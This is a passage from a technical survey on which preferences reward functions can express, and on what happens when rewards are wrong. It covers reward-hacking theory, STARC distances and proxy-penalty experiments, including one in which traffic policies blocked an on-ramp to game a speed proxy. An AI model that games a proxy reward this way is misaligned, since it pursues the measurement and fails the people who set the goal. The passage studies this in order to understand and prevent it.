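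Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which is expected if inexpressibility comes from combining parts of different policies. Random sets are probably harder to express than the tasks people have in mind, so these shares are weak evidence about practice.

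They also tried a designed reward in a standard grid world, where an agent tries to reach a goal without slipping into a fire. Alice accepted two very cautious policies. A learner given the designed reward soon matched one of them, while a learner given the usual reward of 1 for the goal and $-1$ for the fire settled on slightly different behaviour. The designed reward had a large advantage, because Alice had to know which policies she would accept before she could compute the reward.

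Other ways of specifying a task miss different preference orders. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an order like the operator's, in which the two mixed policies tie above the two uniform ones. Markov rewards can't produce this order, but reward machines can. These are small automata that track relevant past events and set the current reward accordingly. Linear temporal logic, which scores a trajectory by whether it satisfies a formula such as "eventually reach state A", can also produce this order, but it can't produce some orders that Markov rewards can.

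Using several rewards at once also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by some vector of Markov rewards. For the machine, GH and HG are the only deterministic policies with one expected hard use from W, since GG has none and HH has 3/2. Two rewards therefore pick them out if one gives 1 per hard use and must have an expected total of at least 1, and the other gives $-1$ per hard use and must have an expected total of at least $-1$.

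### Axioms for a summed reward

Another approach is to start from preferences over whole episodes and work out what conditions they must satisfy for a reward function to produce them. A lottery here is a random choice among episodes, and every policy produces one. The first four axioms in the table come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work in the 1940s. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh added the last two in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022).

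| Axiom | Requirement | Example of an excluded preference |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two lotteries are comparable | Having no view on how safety compares with output |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, keeps their order | Limiting the average number of repairs |
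| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Avoiding repairs whatever the loss of output |
| Memorylessness | The past doesn't affect how continuations rank | Wanting something different the second time |
| Additivity | The past doesn't affect how much better one continuation is than another | Caring three times as much about day two after hard use |

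If preferences satisfy the first four axioms, we can assign each episode a utility so that the preferences rank lotteries over episodes by expected utility. With a fixed horizon, we can turn any such utility into a reward function by recording the full history in the state and giving the utility as a single reward on the last step. The last two axioms concern when a reward function can represent the preferences without the full history in the state.

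Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that memorylessness gives each transition $x$ two numbers, a reward $r(x)$ and a positive multiplier $k(x)$. The utility of $x$ followed by a continuation $\tau$ is

$$u(x \cdot \tau) = r(x) + k(x)\,u(\tau).$$

Additivity is a stronger condition that makes every multiplier 1, which gives the ordinary sum. In the machine example, positive multipliers still can't represent a preference for variety, because they can't reverse the ranking of the day-two actions, but they allow the two other orders that summed rewards rule out. The order HH, GH, GG, HG, for example, becomes possible if the multiplier after surviving hard use is more than twice the one after gentle use, because the gap between HH and HG then exceeds the gap between GH and GG. Of the 24 orders, memorylessness therefore allows 12 and additivity allows 10.

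*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had already derived a similar formula from preferences over state-policy pairs. One added axiom requires indifference between policies that produce the same process, which rules out Alice's preference about the unreached state. Another, dynamic consistency, requires that a plan preferred before an action still be preferred after it. The multiplier then acts as a discount factor that depends on the state and action, and it can exceed 1. Pitis also proves that an ordinary decision process with a fixed discount can always be given the same optimal values as these preferences. A fixed discount can therefore be enough for finding the best policy, but it may reverse the order of worse ones.

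Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replace the last two axioms with one that they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. In terms of utility, it says that for any lotteries A and B,

$$u(x \cdot A) - u(x \cdot B) = \gamma(x)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big),$$

where $\gamma(x)$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma(x) = 1$, suppose a coin toss decides which of two histories occurs, and one of them has to have an extra transition at the start. The axiom says that it makes no difference which one gets it, even if one history is far better than the other. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with such a discount exists exactly when preferences satisfy this axiom and the first four. The taste for variety fails because $\gamma$ would have to be positive after gentle use and negative after hard use.

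Preferences can be defined over histories of every length, with one policy counting as better than another if its histories are preferred from some length onwards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that the preference may therefore alternate between the two policies for a long time before it settles. A fixed horizon avoids this because only the comparison at that horizon matters. The same paper argues that much of the history of rewards has more to do with how easy they are to compute with than with what they can express.

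### Disputes about the axioms

Several authors reject completeness. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without it in 1962, and the philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed values, such as justice and mercy, that may be impossible to compare. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that encoding a goal as a single reward rules out both incomparable and incommensurable values, and that anyone who does it should at least be aware of this. Dominance leaves some policies incomparable, but only because it compares them across several states and steps.

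Independence is harder to defend when there are constraints. Suppose the operator wants the highest output at $m = 0.4$ but allows at most 1/4 of a repair on average. GH is worth 1.4 and needs no repairs. HH is worth 1.5 but needs 1/2 of a repair on average, which is over the limit, so GH ranks higher. If each policy is then mixed equally with GH, GH is still worth 1.4, while the mixture of HH and GH is worth 1.45 and needs 1/4 of a repair, which is within the limit. The mixture containing HH therefore ranks higher, which violates independence.

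Csaba Szepesvári used constrained problems in 2020 to challenge the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues reply with an example like this one and conclude that such objectives don't always fit their definition of a goal. That makes the hypothesis true partly by definition, and the definition can exclude things that people want. For example, a workshop with many machines and one repair crew has a good reason to limit average repairs.

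Risk raises the same issue. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the agent maximises the average total minus $c$ times the variance, then for $c > 2$ it should choose the reward it didn't receive first. The total is then always 1, which gives a score of 1, whereas always choosing 1 gives $1.5 - c/4$. The agent therefore has to remember its first reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal indifference, and a larger state can fix it.

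Enlarging the state can lead this agent to the right action, but it doesn't in general make a variance penalty expressible as a reward function, because the penalty also violates independence. With $c = 4$, a certain 1 ranks above a certain 0, so independence requires an even chance of 1 or 0 to rank above a certain 0 too. But the even chance scores $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, which ranks it below. An objective that ranks a free chance of winning below no chance is a poor candidate for a rational goal, so here the axiom looks more reasonable than the preference.

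### Lexicographic preferences

Someone with lexicographic preferences compares options on one criterion first and uses a second only to break ties. Suppose the operator first minimises expected repairs and then maximises expected output. Starting from a working machine, the expected number of repairs is 0 under GH and GG, and 1/2 under HH and HG. At $m = 0.4$ the order from best to worst is therefore GH, GG, HH, HG.

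A reward function can match this order on the four deterministic policies, but not once stochastic policies are included. If each repair costs 2, GH and GG keep their values of 1.4 and 0.8, while HH falls to 0.5 and HG to 0.2. Suppose a policy uses the machine hard on day one with a small probability $q$ and always uses a working machine hard on day two. It needs $q/2$ repairs on average, so the operator ranks it below GG however small $q$ is. With a repair cost of 2, its value is $1.4 - 0.9q$, which is above GG's whenever $q$ is less than 2/3. A higher cost only lowers this threshold. Under any reward that ranks GH above GG, the policy's value approaches GH's as $q$ approaches 0, so it exceeds GG's when $q$ is small enough. Therefore no reward function produces the operator's order, even if the reward depends on the whole history.

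The operator still has a best policy. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, prove that a fixed-horizon problem has a deterministic optimal policy whenever preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency is one direction of the independence axiom: if B is at least as good as A, then mixing both with the same third lottery leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. The result does not require continuity, so it covers lexicographic preferences.

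Under consistency, two mixtures can also be tied when the original options were not. In another of their examples, a lottery with any chance of an unacceptable event is worse than one with none, and lotteries with some chance of the event are ranked only by how large that chance is. (The constant in the published formula must be negative for this to work.) Two options with different rewards then become equally bad once we mix each with the same chance of the event. No reward function produces this order either, but an optimal policy exists.

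Without consistency, an optimal policy may not exist. Colaço Carr and colleagues construct preferences under which an action is good if a particular first step is certain to occur and bad otherwise. A plan made at the start avoids the action, but once the first step has happened, the decision maker wants to take the action, so no policy is best both at the start and later.

### Quantiles and other nonlinear goals

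Quantiles cause this kind of conflict in ordinary problems. In the three-day machine problem with $m = 0.6$, an operator might maximise the upper median, the largest total that a policy reaches with probability at least 1/2. One policy, starting from a working machine, uses it hard on day one, gently on day two if it still works, and hard on day three. The total is 2.6 or 2 with equal probability, so the upper median is 2.6, which is the highest possible.

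Suppose the machine survives day one and the operator reconsiders. With two days left, gentle use followed by hard use guarantees 1.6, while hard use on both days gives 2 or 1 with equal probability, so its upper median is 2. The operator therefore switches to hard use. An operator who always does this uses the machine hard on all three days. The total is then 3 with probability 1/4, and its upper median is 2, less than the 2.2 guaranteed by two gentle days and a hard one, even though each decision had the highest upper median when the operator made it.

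Gilbert and colleagues describe three responses. The decision maker can re-optimise at every step, stick to the original plan, or look for a compromise that does reasonably well by the standards of every step. They choose to stick to the plan, and find it as follows:

1. Choose a target halfway between the lowest and highest totals still under consideration.
2. Find the policy with the highest probability of reaching the target.
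3. If this probability is high enough for the chosen quantile, raise the target; otherwise lower it.
4. Repeat until the remaining range is as narrow as required.

Step 2 is itself a decision problem, in which the only reward is 1 at the end if the total reaches the target. Whether it does depends on how much the decision maker has already collected. For a target $w$, the algorithm therefore computes a function of the accumulated reward $x$ in each state:

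$$V_{T+1}(s,x) = \begin{cases} 1 & x \ge w \\ 0 & x < w \end{cases}, \qquad V_t(s,x) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V_{t+1}\big(s',\, x + r(s,a)\big).$$

Gilbert and colleagues call this functional backward induction. For the three-day machine, the first target is 1.5, which some policy is certain to reach. The second is 2.25, which the best policy reaches with probability 1/2. The third is 2.625, which requires three successful days of hard use. This has probability 1/4, so the next target is lower. Nine rounds locate the upper median to within 0.01.

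The resulting policy can choose different actions in the same state, depending on past rewards. With a target of 2.6, a machine that works on day two needs gentle use if it earned 1 on day one, because another 1.6 is then certain to reach the target. If it earned 0.6, it needs hard use, because it must earn 2 more.

Tracking past rewards also helps with goals that combine several kinds of reward in a nonlinear way. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes a taxi that can complete three rides in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each before it has to recharge. If each ride in A has weight $a$ and each ride in B has weight $b$, one ride in each is best only when $b \ge 2a$ and $a \ge b$, which is impossible for positive weights. But one ride in each does maximise the product of the two ride counts. Peng and colleagues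 show that a Bellman equation holds for such goals if the state includes the accumulated rewards and the time left. They round the accumulated rewards to a grid, which keeps the computation manageable when there are few kinds of reward and the goal changes smoothly with the accumulated amounts.

### Penalties for divergence from a reference policy

Developers who fine-tune a language model often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The same idea applies to any decision process. Let $\rho$ be a reference policy that gives every action a positive probability, and let $\beta > 0$ set the strength of the penalty. In each state that it visits, a policy with action probabilities $p(a)$ pays

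$$\beta \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{\rho(a)}.$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\rho)$. It is zero if $p$ equals $\rho$ and positive otherwise. If $q(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and continuing optimally, the best $p$ maximises

$$\sum_a p(a)\,q(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\rho) \;=\; \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*),$$

$$\text{where} \quad p^*(a) = \frac{\rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\beta}.$$

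Substituting $p^*$ into the right-hand side of the first line confirms the equality. Only the last term depends on $p$, and it is zero only at $p = p^*$. The optimum is therefore unique, and it gives every action a positive probability.

No reward function ranks policies in the same order as the penalised objective, because under an expected sum of rewards a randomised policy can be best only if some deterministic policy is equally good.

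Backward induction still works, with $\beta \ln Z$ as the value of each state. Suppose the reference policy uses a working machine gently or hard with equal probability, and take $m = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$. On day two, the optimal policy uses a working machine hard with probability 0.77, and the machine is worth 0.785. On day one, gentle use is then worth $0.4 + 0.785 = 1.185$ and hard use $1 + \tfrac12(0.785) = 1.393$, so the optimal policy chooses hard use with probability 0.60. Without the penalty, that probability would be 1 on both days.

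The penalty makes much less difference among deterministic policies, because their order is always one that some reward function produces. A policy that always takes action $a$ in some state incurs a penalty of $-\beta \ln \rho(a)$ there. This amount is fixed for that state and action, so we can subtract it from the ordinary reward to get a reward function that produces the same order. The penalty therefore can't help the operator who wants something different the second time. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* likewise finds that regularised objectives, which add a term for the policy's action probabilities, can't express that kind of order.

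### Criteria that allow backward induction

Backward induction assumes that the best continuation from a state is still best as part of a longer plan. In 1974, L. G. Mitten used this idea to develop ordinal dynamic programming, which doesn't need numerical rewards. Mitten assumed that the decision maker can rank partial plans in each state, and looked for conditions under which these rankings lead to an optimal policy. In 1975, Matthew Sobel gave axioms that imply a policy improvement theorem, also without numerical rewards.

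The theorem of Colaço Carr and colleagues belongs to this tradition, but it starts from a single ranking of lotteries over whole episodes. Its proof follows the one for expected rewards. If a policy is best after every history at step $t+1$, consistency ensures that switching to its continuations never makes an earlier plan worse. The decision maker then only has to pick the best next action at step $t$. A policy is therefore optimal if, after every history, no single change of action gives a better lottery.

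Ranking policies by a quantile of total reward violates the consistency condition. Once the three-day machine has survived day one, hard use on both remaining days has a higher upper median than gentle then hard use. But the machine was equally likely to break on day one, for a total reward of 2. When that case is included with each continuation, gentle then hard use has the higher upper median.

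This theorem allows policies to depend on the full history. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) studies when this dependence is necessary. It replaces rewards with pairwise preferences in a model called a Markov decision contest, which can represent problems with or without a fixed horizon. It proves that Markov policies can be optimal even when history-dependent policies are allowed.

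For criteria that depend only on the distribution of the total reward, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, give a much stricter answer. They prove that in finite-horizon problems without discounting, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the expected total and the exponential utilities

$$U_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda R}\big],$$

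where $R$ is the total reward. A positive $\lambda$ favours risk, a negative one avoids it, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 the formula approaches the expected total. (The worst case, which backward induction also handles, is the limit as $\lambda$ goes to $-\infty$.) At $m = 0.4$, HH has the higher expected total, 1.5 against GH's 1.4. With $\lambda = -1$, HH's possible totals of 1 and 2 give it a utility of only 1.38, so GH ranks higher.

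Exponentials work because $e^{\lambda(x + R)} = e^{\lambda x} e^{\lambda R}$. Whatever the decision maker has already earned multiplies every option by the same positive number and so can't change their order. The Bellman equation becomes

$$v_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,e^{\lambda v_{t+1}(s')} \Big].$$

The preferences given by exponential utilities are also memoryless in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's sense, with multiplier $e^{\lambda r}$. This multiplier is generally not 1, so summed rewards don't represent these preferences.

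Distributional reinforcement learning keeps the entire distribution of total future reward for each state. Marthe and colleagues show that this doesn't let planning optimise any more criteria exactly, but it does make it possible to estimate other criteria for a given policy. With 1,000 quantiles, 50 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the average error in the estimated distribution is 1.25, where the total reward can be as high as 50. The quantile algorithm is consistent with this result because it adds the accumulated reward to the state and then maximises an ordinary expected value.

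### Partial preferences over episodes

People asked to compare trajectories may have no opinion about some pairs. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, therefore start from a partial preorder over trajectories. A single score per trajectory would rank every pair, so they use several. One trajectory is better than another only if it scores at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. The smallest number of scores that reproduces a given preorder is its order dimension, which is NP-hard to compute. Their faster method may use more scores than necessary, but never more than the number of trajectories in the largest mutually incomparable set.

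Drago and colleagues define one policy as dominating another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility that fits the preferences. When the trajectories are completely ranked, this can be tested by comparing, for each level of the ranking, the two policies' probabilities of producing a trajectory at or above that level. For a partial order, their version of the test has to hold for every complete ranking that extends the order, and $n$ trajectories can have as many as $n!$ such rankings. They know of no efficient way to check this and conjecture that the problem is hard.

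Whether one policy dominates another can be tested in time polynomial in the number of trajectories. A set of trajectories can rank at the top of some extension exactly when it includes every trajectory better than at least one of its members. One policy dominates another exactly when, for every such set, it is at least as likely as the other to produce a trajectory in the set. A standard minimum-cut algorithm finds the set where the first policy's probability falls furthest below the second's. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with the horizon, so the test is still impractical for long episodes.

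When no Markov reward expresses a set of preferences, Drago and colleagues look for the reward that comes closest. They use a quadratic program to choose trajectory utilities and step-dependent rewards together, minimising the squared differences between each trajectory's utility and its total reward. Utilities run from 0 to 1 and must differ by at least $\varepsilon$. If the remaining squared error is $\eta$ and the trajectories are completely ranked, optimising the reward instead of the utility loses at most $2\sqrt{\eta}$ in utility.

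This guarantee can be misleading because the program also sets the utilities. Suppose the operator who likes variety ranks the two-day episodes from a working machine as gentle–hard, hard–gentle, hard–hard, gentle–gentle and, much worse than the rest, a breakdown on day one. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the program gives them utilities of 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0. The squared error is only 0.0004, and the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.04. But the fitted reward ranks hard–hard equal to gentle–hard and above hard–gentle, so it no longer reflects the operator's preference for variety. The loss looks small because the program made the differences between the four successful episodes as small as the constraints allowed. The operator's ranking doesn't show how much those differences matter to the operator.

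## When the reward is learned or approximate

A reward function is rarely exactly right, whether it is fitted to someone's judgements or written by hand. Researchers call the reward function that a program optimises the "proxy" and the one that captures what the designer wants the "true reward". A proxy that is right almost everywhere but badly wrong in a few places is usually more dangerous than one that is slightly wrong everywhere.

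### How much error the order tolerates

Suppose every proxy reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. With $k$ steps left, a policy collects $k$ rewards, so its proxy value is within $k\varepsilon$ of its true value. The errors for two policies can have opposite signs, so the gap between their values can change by up to $2k\varepsilon$. If the true gap in some state exceeds $2k\varepsilon$, the proxy ranks the two policies correctly there. For the same reason, the true value of a policy that is optimal for the proxy is at most $2k\varepsilon$ below the true optimum.

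At $m = 0.4$, HH leads GH by 0.1 from a working machine on day one. Two steps remain, so the order is safe for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.025. This limit is cautious, because it assumes that the two policies have no visits in common. The exact change in the gap between policies $\pi$ and $\sigma$ is

$$\sum_{t,s,a}\big(d_t^\pi(s,a) - d_t^\sigma(s,a)\big)\big(\hat r_t(s,a) - r_t(s,a)\big),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy and $r$ the true reward. It can't exceed $\varepsilon$ times the total difference in visit counts.

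On average, HH has 3/2 hard uses and 1/2 a repair, while GH has one gentle use and one hard use. The counts differ by 1 for gentle use, 1/2 for hard use and 1/2 for repair, or 2 in total. If the errors are the same on both days, the ranking cannot change while $\varepsilon$ is below 0.05. At 0.05, the proxy can assign 0.45 to gentle use, 0.95 to hard use and $-0.05$ to repair, which makes both policies worth 1.4. If the errors can vary by day, an error in hard use on day one no longer partly cancels against one on day two. The counts then differ by 3 in total, and the limit drops to about 0.033.

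As with wrong transition models, small reward errors can reverse the ranking of two policies only if their values are close. When a reversal happens, the true gap and the proxy gap add up to at most $2k\varepsilon$.

### Reward hacking as an inversion

Skalse and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on reward hacking, ask only whether a proxy ever gets the order of two policies backwards. Let $J$ be the average value under the true reward and $\hat J$ the average value under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\sigma$ with

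$$J(\pi) > J(\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi) < \hat J(\sigma).$$

Suppose the true value of $m$ is 0.4 and the proxy uses 0.8. If the machine starts out working, switching from HH to GG raises the proxy value from 1.5 to 1.6 but lowers the true value from 1.5 to 0.8. The proxy also reverses the ranking of GH relative to HH, and of GG relative to HG.

A tie under one reward function and a strict ranking under the other doesn't count as an inversion. A proxy can therefore omit part of the true reward and still be unhackable, though it is hard to tell in advance which omissions are safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never inverts the ranking of two sets of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning it above cleaning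 the other two rooms, although those two are worth more together. Rewarding all three rooms equally is safe when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It is not safe when the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

The machine also has safe simplifications. When the true $m$ is 0.4, a proxy with $m = 0.5$ does not reverse the order of any two of the four deterministic policies starting from a working machine. It ties GH and HH at 1.5 and keeps HG third and GG fourth. A proxy with $m = 0$, which gives no reward for output from gentle use, is also safe for these four policies, since it only ties GH and HG.

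Randomised policies remove this safety. Suppose the operator picks a policy at the start, HH with probability 0.9 and GG with probability 0.1. At $m = 0.5$ this mixture is worth 1.45 and GH is worth 1.5. At the true $m = 0.4$ the mixture is worth 1.43 and GH is worth 1.4. Both are within 0.1 of the best policy under either reward function, so the error in $m$ can also reverse the order of near-optimal policies.

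### Two theorems, one correction

Skalse and colleagues prove that this contrast is general. Their first theorem is the reward version of the result about wrong transition models. If a set of stationary policies contains a policy and all small adjustments to it, two reward functions are unhackable on that set only if they rank its policies in the same order or one of them ranks them all equally.

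Their second theorem holds for any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line. For any true reward, some proxy is then unhackable without giving the same order or making all the policies tie. The original statement required only that two of the policies have different visit counts, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected this condition in 2026. If the visit counts all lie on one line, every difference in value is a multiple of the same number, so a reward function can only keep the whole order, reverse it or make all the policies tie. Any set of just two policies with different visit counts, such as GG and HH, is therefore a counterexample to the original statement.

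We can prove the corrected version by continuously changing the true reward into its negative, which reverses every strict comparison between policies. A comparison must become a tie before it reverses, so the reward function at the first new tie makes some previously unequal policies equal without reversing any comparison. The path must avoid reward functions that make all policies tie. Such a path exists whenever the visit counts do not all lie on one line, because the reward functions to avoid then form a set with too few dimensions to block every path.

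Both papers assume discounting and no fixed horizon. The second theorem holds unchanged for a fixed horizon, because its proof relies only on values being linear in the rewards.

The first theorem also carries over if policies may depend on the step. Small changes to a policy that gives every action positive probability can then shift the visit counts in every direction the dynamics allow. The policy's value under each reward function is linear in these counts, so some small change raises one value and lowers the other, unless the two reward functions rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value.

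This argument fails for an operator who doesn't know which day it is. With a fixed horizon, stationary policies cover only a thin slice of the possible visit counts, and a wrong proxy can be entirely safe on that slice. An operator who uses a working machine hard with probability $q$ on either day earns

$$\big(m + (1-m)q\big)\Big(2 - \frac q2\Big)$$

from a working machine. For every $m$ below 2/3, this increases with $q$ all the way from 0 to 1. Proxies with $m = 0.4$ and $m = 0.6$ therefore rank all of this operator's policies identically, though they disagree about GH and HH.

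### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish a trivial inversion from a disastrous one, which is a reason to define a distance between reward functions. Comparing the rewards numerically doesn't work, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the order of policies the same. A reward function with tiny values is also numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

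Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, first remove the differences that don't matter. The method has three steps:

1. Replace each reward function by a standard version that is the same for all reward functions differing only by potential shaping or redistribution over next states. One way is to choose a fixed policy and replace each reward by the advantage of that action over the policy.
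2. Divide the result by its length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions give the same start-average order. The paper covers discounted problems, but the method also works for a fixed horizon, with the step-dependent equivalence theorem replacing the discounted one.

For a machine that starts in W, let HH be the fixed policy. Hard use and repair have zero advantage over it, and gentle use has an advantage of $m - 0.5$ on day one and $m - 1$ on day two. At $m = 0.4$ these are $-0.1$ and $-0.6$, or $-0.16$ and $-0.99$ after dividing by the length of the vector they form. The table uses half the Euclidean distance between normalized vectors, so values run from 0 to 1. Its last column gives the most true value an operator can lose by switching to a policy that the proxy ranks at least as high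 as the current one, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Proxy $m$ | Distance from true $m = 0.4$ | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 100% |

The last row shows the switch from HH, the best policy, to GG, the worst. A different fixed policy would give different distances, but they would still be zero in the same cases.

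Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that loss and distance are always tied together in this way. For every STARC distance $D$ in a given environment there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $\hat J(\sigma) \ge \hat J(\pi)$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\sigma) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max J - \min J\big)\,D(r, \hat r).$$

There is also a constant $L > 0$ such that, for any $r$ and $\hat r$, the loss for some pair of policies is at least $L(\max J - \min J)D(r,\hat r)$. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and any other distance that satisfies both bounds agrees with this one up to constant factors. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't give a numerical bound on the loss until they are computed. In the table, the loss is between 1.7 and 1.9 times the distance.

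To test the idea, they generated 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random problems with 32 states and four actions, and measured how well 223 distances predicted the loss from optimising one reward function instead of the other. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with this loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, two earlier distances computed with the same norm. A different choice of norms, however, lowered EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

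Distances estimated from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward function and a potential-shaped copy of it was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is zero. Sampling noise can only increase the estimate. The estimates still ranked four altered reward functions in the expected order, with the negative of the original furthest away at 1.7.

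These distances can also measure how wrong an inferred reward is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that when a program infers rewards from behaviour, very mild errors in its model of how people choose can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, if an operator facing a one-day choice uses the machine hard 51% of the time, a program that assumes people choose better actions more often will infer that hard use has the higher reward. At 49% it will infer the opposite. The two inferred reward functions are as far apart as possible, although the behaviour hardly differs.

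### Whether inversion is too strict a test

Training visits a sequence of policies rather than comparing all pairs, and most inversions may involve policies it would never reach. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict for this reason. A dishwashing robot is unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that a reward for clean dishes ranks such a solution too low. They suggest ignoring inversions with a small true loss, or weighting each one by how likely training is to reach it.

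They start with the strict test partly because nobody can yet predict which policies training will visit, and small improvements in a training method sometimes cause sudden changes in behaviour. In several published experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then collapsed as the proxy kept rising. An early policy with a low proxy value and a high true value can therefore lead people to trust a proxy that later proves unreliable.

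*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls unhackability too restrictive and proposes a test based on how designers choose proxies. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, which the paper calls the base policy. A reward function is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it can produce a policy with a lower true value than the base policy.

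Whether the machine's proxy passes now depends on the base policy. Suppose the true $m$ is 0.4 and the proxy $m$ is 0.8. The proxy's best policy is then GH, which has a true value of 1.4. If the base policy tosses a fair coin each day, the two reward functions have a correlation of 0.84, and GH improves on the base policy's true value of 1.225. So the proxy isn't hackable in this sense, although it ranks GG and HH in the wrong order. If the base policy is HH, the correlation is perfect, because HH never uses the machine gently and the proxy is wrong only about the reward for gentle use. But optimising the proxy then lowers the true value from 1.5 to 1.4, despite the perfect correlation.

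Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit how far the new policy may move from the base policy. Let $J$ and $\hat J$ now be average rewards per step, $\pi_b$ the base policy, $\kappa$ the correlation, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviations of the two rewards over the base policy's visits. Then for any policy that takes no state and action outside those visits,

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_b)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac1\kappa\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_b)}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(d^\pi(s,a) - d^{\pi_b}(s,a)\big)^2}{d^{\pi_b}(s,a)}.$$

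The visit counts $d$ are shares that add up to 1. To see why the bound holds, suppose both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the base policy's visits. The proxy is then $\kappa$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with variance $1-\kappa^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the visits can move the remainder's average by at most the square-root term. This argument doesn't need discounting, so the bound also holds for a fixed horizon, with rewards that don't depend on the step and visit counts divided by $T$. For the coin-tossing operator who switches to GH, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.13 over the two days, and the actual gain is 0.175.

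The bound suggests optimising the proxy minus a penalty for changing the visit counts. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in three simulators, in a small grid world and on a language-model task. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short journeys. Policies trained on speed alone had their cars block a motorway on-ramp, which kept the motorway moving but left everyone on the ramp stuck. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

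| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |

Penalising changes in action probabilities, as language-model developers usually do, gave no clear improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and insulin tasks. Slightly lowering the insulin dose at each step barely changes the action probabilities, but over 5,760 steps it can take a patient far outside the healthy range. For a language model that writes a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

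These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't identify that strength. Staying near the base policy also limits how much the program can improve. In the pandemic task, the penalised policy closed only about a tenth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

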